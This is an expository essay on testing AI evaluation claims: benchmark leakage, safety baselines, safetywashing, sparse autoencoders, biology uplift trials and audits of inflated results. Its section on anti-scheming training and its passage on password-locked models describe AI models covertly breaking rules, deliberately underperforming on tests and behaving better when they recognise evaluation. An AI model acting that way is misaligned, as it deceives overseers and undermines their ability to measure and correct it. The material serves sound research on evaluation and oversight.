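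Minor changes to the questions barely improved resistance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, resistance after heavy contamination was 0.852 for the original questions and 0.859 with words replaced by synonyms. Combining six kinds of changes raised it to 0.889, but fidelity fell to 0.686, so the clean model's results changed on nearly a third of the questions. Sun and colleagues found no method that significantly improved resistance on every benchmark they tried it on while keeping fidelity high.

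A language model can also write new questions based on the old ones. On the two benchmarks tested, this gave resistance of 0.89 to 0.98 but fidelity of only 0.66 to 0.77. Questions with low fidelity can still be good, but they no longer measure quite the same thing. Some rewrites also introduced errors. One turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

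Translation into Chinese looked like an exception on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places. It raised resistance after heavy contamination from 0.597 to 0.959, with a fidelity of 0.962. But the clean models probably failed most of these questions in both languages, which would automatically make fidelity high. On MMLU, translation barely improved resistance and lowered fidelity to 0.761.

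Fidelity matters less when comparing two systems than when preserving an old benchmark's meaning. If the rewritten items are valid and the system and baseline are both tested on them, the comparison is still fair, though on a slightly different test. Resistance is essential because any remaining benefit from the leak may help only one of them.

### Giving every model the same practice

A model may do well because its developers trained it on many similar problems, even if no test item leaked. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes training every model on the same relevant examples before testing it. Suppose a new model scores 70% and an older one 55%, but after this training they score 76% and 73%. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to three, so most of it came from familiarity with the task.

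This repair needs access to both models' weights, or at least a service for training them further. It also changes the claim from how well the models work as supplied to how well they work after practice. If the new model has memorized some leaked test answers, practice on other examples won't remove that advantage.

Baselines without pretraining need no such adjustment, though they can't remove a leak on the system's side.

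### SWE-bench Verified

Leaks and faulty grading can make each other worse, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

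That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The share is probably lower among the 362 problems the auditors didn't pick, because they picked ones they had reason to think were faulty. Akhtar and colleagues treat the case as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than by the models' limits.

An overly strict test is a bigger problem when solutions have leaked. A system that works only from the task description may write a correct program and fail, while one that has memorized the original fix can match details missing from the description. If none of the 82 problems could be solved without such knowledge, a system without it could score at most 83.6%. The true limit is probably higher, since some correct programs will pass by chance. But an improvement on these particular problems could reflect better recall.

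Removing the faulty problems from both the system's and the baseline's results would fix the grading but not the leak. Fixing the leak would require running both on new problems, with tests that accept any correct solution.

### What may still be claimed

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can tell whether a test has leaked. Angulo and colleagues therefore accept "unknown" as an answer on their reporting form, which is better than inviting developers to guess. They also had two outside coders check what 41 documents disclose about leakage. No document addressed all five routes. But on many questions the coders agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the more detailed results are unreliable.

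"Unknown" should count as "may have seen the test" when judging what a result supports, even if a recitation test comes back clean. To put both sides in the "neither" row, the tester needs items that are new to both and a record showing that neither found the answers during the test. The table assumes that leakage never lowers a score, that conditions were otherwise equal, and that "ahead" means ahead by more than chance would explain.

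| Who may have seen the test | Claim allowed if the system is ahead | Claim allowed if it is not ahead | Most useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The system is better on this kind of item, by the measured gap and its margin of error | The system has shown no gain; a useful gain is ruled out only if the whole interval is below the margin that matters | Repeat the test under changed conditions |
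| Only the system | The system scores higher on this test, which may be due to leakage | The system has shown no gain, and leakage can't be the reason | Test both on fresh items |
| Only the baseline | The system is better, and its true lead may be larger than the measured one | None, because leakage may hide a real gain | Use a clean baseline of similar strength, or fresh items |
| Both | The system scores higher on this test, which may be due to better recall | None, because leakage may hide a real gain | Test both on items newer than either one's training data |

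## Testing claimed safety gains

Safety claims also depend on what a model or method is compared with, and different claims need different baselines.

| Claim | Baselines | What they help to show |
|---|---|---|
| This method makes the model safer | The untreated model, and the same model with a plain instruction | Whether the method does more than a sentence in the prompt |
| This tool reveals what the model is doing | A linear classifier, a prompt, and the same tool applied to a randomly initialized network | Whether the tool found something that the model learned and that simpler methods miss |
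| This model adds little danger | People with ordinary internet access | Whether the model lets people do more than they already could |

### Methods that make a model safer

Suppose developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and test three versions:

| Version | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 30% | 2% |
| Untreated model, told to refuse harmful requests | 12% | 4% |
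| Trained model | 8% | 15% |

Training lowered compliance with harmful requests by 22 points, but a plain instruction lowered it by 18. The other four points came with an 11-point rise in refusals of harmless requests. The test needs to measure both because a program that refuses everything, the trivial predictor for this kind of test, would get a perfect result on harmful requests.

The training may still be worthwhile if it is harder to circumvent than the instruction. To check, testers should make the same number of attempts to talk each version out of refusing. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a model tested with one attempt per request can look far safer than one tested with 100. Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety test that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Companies use different attacks,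 attempt limits and judges, so the safety scores in their reports are hard to compare. Testers should also adapt their attacks to the safeguards they are testing.

### When capability explains a safety score

A new model may do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and training compute. Developers can therefore present gains in general capability as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

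To apply this idea to a particular claim, a tester can plot safety scores against capability scores for many models and fit a line with slope b. The gain that capability doesn't predict is:

remaining gain = rise in safety score − b × rise in capability score

Suppose b is 0.8, and a new model scores 70 on capability and 78 on safety, while its predecessor scored 50 and 60. The safety score rose by 18 points, but the 20-point rise in capability predicts 16 of them. If equally capable models often differ by four points on the safety benchmark, the remaining two points are within normal variation.

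Greater capability can itself make a system safer, so subtracting its effect can remove a real improvement. A more capable model may be better at telling a nurse's question about overdoses from a threat, and it may make fewer mistakes in medical advice. Patients benefit whatever the cause, so the effect of capability should count when the claim is that a new model is safer than the old one. Developers who credit a particular safety technique need to compare the same model with and without it, which also avoids having to estimate the effect of capability.

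Correlations across models have other limits. Models from one company share data and training methods, so dozens of models provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also have a low correlation. An increase in capability may also improve one aspect of safety and worsen another, for instance by making a model less prone to accidents but more useful to an attacker.

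Two years later, Ulurmak and Kurban still considered the relationship between capability and robust safety poorly understood. They recommend reporting a model's capability, its behavior under attack and its developer's disclosures separately, because a single safety score could hide a decline in one if another rose. Their audit of ten models illustrates the approach but is too small and exploratory to show how the three are related.

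### Training against covert behavior

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for reducing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, ran the study. As a proxy for scheming, they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

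The researchers used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in all, that differed greatly from the training material. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. Because the researchers designed the evaluations to bring out covert behavior, neither figure estimates how often it happens in ordinary use. They also applied the training to a model they had given a hidden goal. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but further attempts to provoke misbehavior still succeeded.

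The 13% is the rate for the untreated model. The plain-instruction baseline would be the original o3 with the same principles in its prompt. Comparing the trained model with it would separate the effect of the training from the effect of providing the principles.

A larger difficulty is that the models often recognized the tests, mentioning in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

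Better test recognition alone could greatly lower a model's measured rate of covert action. Suppose a model acts covertly 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 20% of tests, its measured rate is 8.2%. If training raised recognition to 90% and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall to 1.9%, but the model would still act covertly 10% of the time when it believed the situation was real.

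One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. The tester can also compare the trained and untreated models only in environments where neither mentions a test. This is less reliable because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has, and because the remaining environments may differ from the excluded ones in other ways.

### Steering a model with sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, partly in the hope of detecting deception or harmful intent. One of their most popular tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. An SAE approximates this list as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a dictionary that often contains tens of thousands:

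activations ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. An SAE learns its features without labels. Another language model then usually reads the text that activates a feature and writes a short description, such as "mentions of living rooms". If features correspond to concepts the original model uses, researchers could monitor them, or steer the model by strengthening or weakening them.

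Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested SAEs against simpler methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the steering task, a method had to make the model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response to an instruction. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

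score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero in any category makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish text that contained the concept from text that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on this task.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
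|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (further training of a small add-on to the model) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (the researchers' own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, with features chosen using labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations. Both were much better than SAEs at detecting concepts, though the probe was worse than SAEs at steering. Prompting and the difference in means steered better than SAEs, but some other simple methods did not.

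Most methods had an advantage over the ordinary SAE in the detection task because they learned from 144 labeled examples per concept, while the SAE relied on an automatically written description of one feature. When the researchers used the same examples to choose the feature, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the gap came from the choice of feature. The researchers acknowledge that poor descriptions contributed to the gap. But choosing features that were better at detection didn't improve steering.

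Counting words scored 0.914, which is 94% of the best method's improvement over guessing. A high detection score on these texts is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything deeper than vocabulary.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched features to tags such as "baseball" that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches and repeated the steering test on the larger Gemma model. With tags from several of the sites, SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better.

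However, the comparison with LoRA isn't matched, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts. The new tags seem to have been easier, since scores for prompting rose too, so LoRA might also have done better on them. Keeping only the best matches also changes the claim from "SAEs can steer toward a given concept" to "some SAE features steer well". The evidence for the second claim is fairly good. Even when Jørgensen and Hansen selected features only by the posts that activated them, strengthening those features usually had the expected effect on the model's writing.

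Other researchers also think the choice of features is the main problem. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that mainly reflect patterns in the input from those with an understandable effect on the output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers. A new rule for selecting features improved steering by about 53% over the previous best rule.

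Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow prompts. It is still a fair test of whether SAEs give developers useful control, since anyone can write a prompt. Showing that a feature represents a particular concept doesn't require the SAE to beat a prompt, and a better baseline for that claim is to strengthen a randomly chosen feature by the same amount.

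A tester can also steer with raw activations instead of an SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark in which a model must respond in a chosen language. The difference in means scored 84.5 when researchers calculated it from raw activations and 42.3 when they used SAE features. The two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

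### Detecting harmful intent

A monitoring tool has to recognize harmful requests, including those phrased in ways it wasn't trained on. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with linear probes on this task. They trained each method on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to trick a model into complying. They then tested each method on new datasets with new jailbreaks.

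The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model just to repeat a harmful sentence in capital letters. A detector that reacts only to alarming words would wrongly flag these.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new data. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the researchers gave them the SAE's approximation of the activations, which suggests the SAE discards some of the relevant information.

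After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research lower priority, but it didn't call SAEs useless. SAE features had helped with this experiment by revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences, which the linear probes might otherwise have learned.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison with 113 datasets. They asked whether adding SAEs to a researcher's existing set of tools would improve the results:

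1. Train five conventional kinds of classifier on the model's activations.
2. Choose the one that does best on validation data, which is separate from the test.
3. Record its test score.
4. Add classifiers that use SAE features to the set, and repeat the choice and the test.

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding a tool can lower the test score if the tool is selected because it did well on the validation data by luck.

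The researchers expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tested them with very little data and with unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in either case. A single SAE classifier did worse on average than logistic regression in tests with wrong labels or with examples that differed from the training data.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that, contrary to the team's hopes, promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong baseline. For instance, SAEs seemed good at finding mislabeled examples and misleading patterns in datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

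In an online exchange with the DeepMind researchers, Sam Marks disputed that experiments with small sets of features test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply. The results of these studies also may not apply where a linear probe can't be trained. A probe needs labeled examples, and some of the labels most relevant to safety don't exist. For example, when a model's honest answer matches the answer it expects the user to want, nobody can tell from the text whether the model was being honest or trying to please the user. An SAE could still be useful in such cases, but a study in which every example has a label can't show whether it is.

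### Random networks as a baseline

Researchers often judge the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by whether a language model can describe them and then use the description to predict which texts will activate them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly to SAEs trained on the activations of trained models.

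An SAE can score well on a random network because the network still receives real text. If each word produces its own pattern of activations, the SAE can learn a feature for a particular word, which is easy to describe. A high score may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely testing random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

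In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted the SAE. One version fixed the features' directions at random values. Another fixed the patterns that determine when each feature activates. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

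Their headline results compare restricted SAEs with fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activation from a description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Guessing scores 0.50 on the first two measures, so the restricted SAEs recovered about 93% and 86% of the fully trained SAEs' advantage over guessing.

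But the soft-frozen SAE isn't very random, because it still has a lot of room to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Within that limit, a direction that starts out unrelated to a concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in the smaller Gemma model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

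The other two versions are better baselines, and they did worse than the full SAE on some measures. They scored about 0.57 to 0.63 at editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the full SAE. In one typical setting, they reproduced about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the full SAE. However, random directions matched the full SAE at detecting a concept with one feature in at least one setting, at 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will fit almost any concept by chance. Training therefore seems to improve SAEs in ways that only some measures detect.

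Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

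### Finding what nobody was looking for

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe or similar classifier, given the same labels, when the target is known. They find SAEs more attractive when one dictionary of features can serve many questions.

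Claims of discovery need a baseline too. The DeepMind team thought it could plausibly have found the formatting differences without SAEs, given more time. A fair test would therefore compare the problems people find with SAEs to those they find with ordinary tools in the same time. A tester could plant known flaws in 20 models, assign auditors at random to work with or without SAEs, and count the flaws found and false alarms raised in each group.

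Successful steering shows what an edit does, but explaining how the unedited model works takes further evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers edited activations along a direction with two parts. One part reflected the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer by a route the model didn't normally use.

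### A control group for claims about danger

Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but these tests don't show whether a model helps a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 153 beginners. One group could use language models, and the other had ordinary internet access. The researchers registered their statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results.

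In the group with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the full series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. Without the control group, readers would have known only that a few beginners succeeded with a model's help, and might have credited the model for their success.

The trial had so few successes that its estimate is very uncertain, so it doesn't prove that the models were harmless. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have greatly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. When the researchers pooled the results of the individual tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

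Both intervals include a doubling of the success rate, so if that is the smallest effect that matters, the question is not settled. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Researchers can get more information from a smaller trial by recording how far each person progresses. This trial tested models from mid-2025, so its results can't support a claim about newer ones.

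If the control group can also use last year's models, the trial measures only what the new model adds to them. Suppose five successive models each raise the success rate by a fifth over the one before. Each increase may look small, but together they multiply the original rate by about 2.5. A developer who claims that a model adds little danger should therefore say whether the comparison is with the internet alone or with the models people already have, and ideally should run both comparisons.

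### Why a low score needs a stronger test

Developers who claim a capability gain want their model to score as high as possible, and those who claim that a model isn't dangerous benefit from a low score. They can get one, even unintentionally, through weak elicitation, which means putting too little effort into the prompts, tools and tuning that bring out what a model can do. Other choices change their effect in the same way:

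| Choice | Effect on a claim of higher capability | Effect on a claim of low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts or tools for the new model | Hides part of the gain | Makes the model look safer |
| A weak baseline or control group | Exaggerates the gain | Exaggerates the danger |
| Too few items or people | May leave a real gain unproven | May leave a real danger undetected |
| Many attempts, with only the best counted | Exaggerates the gain if the baseline gets fewer | Shows what a persistent user might achieve |

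Elicitation can greatly affect a model's score. Astra scored between 35.2% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness and reasoning settings. If the benchmark's games had tested a dangerous skill, a developer could have truthfully reported the lowest score and still given a misleading impression of the model's ability.

The stress test for a claim of low danger is stronger elicitation. The tester should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals don't measure skill, and give it better tools, more time and more attempts. Further training on similar tasks can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Suppose people with internet access succeed 20% of the time, and people with the model succeed 22% of the time with a basic prompt, 31% with good tools and 33% after further training. The estimated uplift grows from 2 percentage points to 13. If the score is still rising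 at the highest level of effort, the tester hasn't yet found the limit of what the model can do.

Testers can check their elicitation on a model whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the skills without the password. If a team can't recover an ability hidden in this way, its failure to find a dangerous ability in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Recovering the hidden ability is less conclusive, because a model that deliberately does badly on tests (one of the covert actions counted in the study of o3) may hide its skill in a way that is harder to undo.

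A team of experts with a month to build tools can get more from a model than a beginner with a weekend, so developers could object that extreme elicitation exaggerates the danger. The tester should therefore decide in advance which users the claim covers and give the model as much support as those users could realistically obtain. The control group should get equal support. For example, if an expert teaches the group using the model to write good prompts, another expert should spend as long teaching the control group to search the internet.

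## How many inflated claims the checks catch, and what they miss

An audit applies one check to a set of published claims and counts how many fail. Several audits report high failure rates, but those rates describe particular fields and don't measure what share of inflated claims a check would catch.

### Three early audits

McGreivy and Hakim reviewed claims that neural networks solve differential equations faster than standard methods (*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, 2024). Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach reran neural recommendation systems and compared them with simple ones (*Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, 2019). Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting patients' outcomes (*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, 2019).

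| Audit | Papers included | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGreivy and Hakim | All they could find by April 2023 that solved fluid-related equations and compared speed with a standard solver | Neither accuracy nor running time was equal, or the standard solver was inefficient | 60 of 76 claims of an advantage (79%) |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Long papers on deep learning for recommendation at four conference series, 2015 to 2018 | The system didn't consistently beat simple, tuned methods in a rerun | 6 of 7 reproducible papers, out of 18 |
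| Christodoulou and colleagues | Medical studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that compared both kinds of model | Any of five possible sources of bias | 137 of 282 comparisons at high risk of bias |

The first audit's rule about accuracy matters because a standard solver can trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1%, or one second to reach 3%. A neural network that reaches 3% in half a second is 200 times as fast as the first run but only twice as fast as the second, which is the fair comparison because the errors are equal.

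McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the failed comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers on simple problems, with a stronger baseline. The baseline beat the neural network in seven. In two others, the network's advantage shrank from up to a thousandfold to sevenfold, and in the last it roughly halved. If these reruns are right, all ten claims were inflated, but three of the methods still had a real advantage. A weak baseline is therefore good evidence that a gain is smaller than reported, but weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

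In the recommendation audit, the researchers could rerun only seven of the 18 papers, even after requesting code and data for the others and waiting 30 days. The failure rate across all 18 would have been 33% if the remaining 11 had all passed and 94% if they had all failed. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), a larger study by the same group, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems.

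The reruns also uncovered faults that a comparison of published scores would have missed. The code for two of the seven papers used test results to decide how long to train the model. Another system, SpectralCF, beat every baseline by a wide margin on the data split its developers had published. But the mix of popular and unpopular items in that test set was very different from what the random split described in the paper would produce. On new random splits, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular items to everyone.

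Christodoulou and colleagues measured an average gap, so their audit doesn't show what share of claims failed. Most of the studies scored models by AUC (another name for AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. In the comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning's average lead was equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average lead was zero, with an interval equivalent to changing that 0.75 to anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. Machine learning could therefore still have a modest advantage on average, and individual models could have a larger one. The audit also excluded papers that introduced a new modeling method, where inventors are most likely to favor their own work.

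### Audits from 2026

*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) adapts McGreivy and Hakim's rules to topology optimization, in which a program decides where to place material so that a structure performs well, for instance by being as stiff as possible. Yang and Wang drew a random sample of articles but could use only those with openly accessible text. Of the 28 articles that claimed a speed advantage, language models judged that eight (29%) lacked a comparison at equal quality or time. After reviewing the verdicts, the researchers raised the count to 11 (39%). Including partial and suspected violations of either rule brings the total to 24 (86%).

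The same 28 articles can therefore support very different headlines. Yang and Wang warn against comparing their rate with the 79% from fluid mechanics, because the two studies cover different fields and also sampled articles and judged efficiency differently.

Reading the articles was also a poor way to find slow baselines. None of the 28 articles clearly broke the rule about efficient solvers, but 15 gave too little information to judge. Seven linked public code, and Yang and Wang completed a full comparison for four of those. The advantage held in two, shrank from at least 2,280-fold to 3.6-fold in one, and reversed in the other.

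They also examined two methods from outside the sample in more detail. One was Optimize Any Topology (OAT), which generates designs with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The researchers changed the comparison one step at a time:

| Comparison | OAT's speed advantage |
|---|---|
| Times from the published article | 134-fold |
| Both released programs on the same computer | 78.6-fold |
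| A more efficient version of the classical program, with a fixed number of steps | 18.6-fold |
| The efficient version, stopped once its design is as good as OAT's | 3.5-fold |

Most of OAT's advantage came from comparing it with a slow classical program and letting that program continue after it had matched OAT. The last row favors the classical program, because the researchers found the stopping point after the runs and an engineer wouldn't know it in advance. With other problems and quality rules, OAT's advantage ranged from 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold.

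A much larger audit covers graph learning, which makes predictions from networks of linked items. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. Of the papers analyzed, 67.1% had at least one result significantly worse than one already published for the same method. Many readers would take this as a sign of badly tuned baselines.

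The way the audit counts probably explains some of the 67.1%. If a paper reports 20 baseline results and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Ritzert didn't correct for this, and also compared each result with the best one on record, which may partly reflect luck or a slightly different test. When results are counted individually, at most 29.6% fell short on any dataset. Still, in 38.5% of cases, using the better result at least halved a method's distance from the best known score, and noise is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The audit doesn't show how many of the newly proposed methods would have lost to the better baselines.

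Some audits can't refute the claims they check. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) sampled papers that use a language model to compare systems. It found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, an 80-item test, and none exceeded the benchmark's measured noise. All 17 claims remain unsettled, because a real improvement could be too small to detect with 80 items.

### Why a failure rate is not a catch rate

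A check's catch rate is the share of inflated claims that it flags. To measure it, auditors would have to know which claims are truly inflated, including those that passed. Audits report the share of all checked claims that fail, which mixes three things:

failure rate = share inflated × catch rate + share sound × false alarm rate

In an invented example, 30 of 100 claims are inflated. The check catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the 70 sound claims. It therefore flags 18 inflated claims and seven sound ones, so 18 of its 25 flags are correct. The other 12 inflated claims are among the 75 that pass, so a claim that passes has a 16% chance of being inflated, down from 30% before the check.

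An auditor who saw only the 25 flags couldn't infer the 60%. The check would also flag 25 claims if 50 of the claims were inflated, it caught 46% of those, and its false alarm rate was 4%. Then 23 of the flags would be right, and 27 inflated claims would pass.

The same check also gives very different results in different fields:

| Inflated claims among 100 | Flags that are right | Inflated claims among those that pass |
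|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| 30 | 18 of 25 (72%) | 12 of 75 (16%) |
| 80 | 48 of 50 (96%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

Researchers tend to audit fields where they already suspect a problem, so the failure rates they find are probably higher than the rate for AI claims overall. Their selection rules may also leave out the fields where complex models do best. Lukas acknowledges that his synthesis of 15 fields excluded ones like language modeling, where complex models clearly do better. Ellington and colleagues found that automatic baselines matched or beat published models on 12 of 36 tasks, but they drew those tasks from leading science journals, so this isn't a general rate either.

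The check also misses inflated claims that nobody can rerun. In the recommendation audit, 39% of the papers were reproducible. If the same share of the 30 inflated claims in the invented example were reproducible, the check could test about 12 and would catch seven instead of 18. Inflated claims may be harder to reproduce than sound ones, in which case it would catch even fewer.

Evaluations of language models often leave out details needed to rerun them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an audit in which 49.1% of studies reported the exact prompt and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) found that none of eight papers on agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the software environment. One person scored the papers in a single pass, so the study is only a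 pilot.

A secondhand account may also make an audit sound more conclusive than it was. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) write that Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate the gains in seven reinforcement-learning papers and failed to see improvements. Chandak and colleagues had corrected the starting scores but had not retested the trained models.

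Researchers could estimate a catch rate by planting flaws. They might take 40 sound comparisons, secretly weaken the baseline in 20, and ask reviewers to find the weakened ones. If the reviewers found 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. The share of the other 20 that reviewers wrongly flagged would give a false alarm rate. The catch rate would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

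### What can pass every check

A matched comparison can be accurate even when the test doesn't measure the ability the developers name, and a simple baseline sometimes reveals this. Developers of graph-learning systems want to show that their methods make good use of the links between items, so a natural baseline is a plain neural network that ignores the links. Ritzert found that the best known plain network beat every other kind of method on a dataset called Cornell in 57.3% of the papers that used it. A high score on Cornell is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned anything from the links.

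This works because the tester can remove the links and keep everything else, but nobody knows how to build a model that lacks only "reasoning" or "medical judgment". The shortcut that produces a high score may also be too complicated for a simple baseline to find. Lukas describes networks for detecting COVID-19 that relied on hospital tags or the word "portable" on X-ray images instead of signs of disease. Such a network could easily beat a simple model that can't read images, and the comparison would seem to confirm its medical skill. Images from a hospital that labels its X-rays differently would be a better test.

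The choice of measure can hide a problem too. Suppose a model predicts risks of 10% and 20% for two groups of patients whose true risks are 5% and 10%. It ranks the groups correctly, so its AUC is the same as if its predictions were right. But a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would treat the second group unnecessarily. In 56 of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, the researchers didn't address whether predicted risks matched actual ones. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes that 2019 audit itself for comparing the two kinds of model only by AUC.

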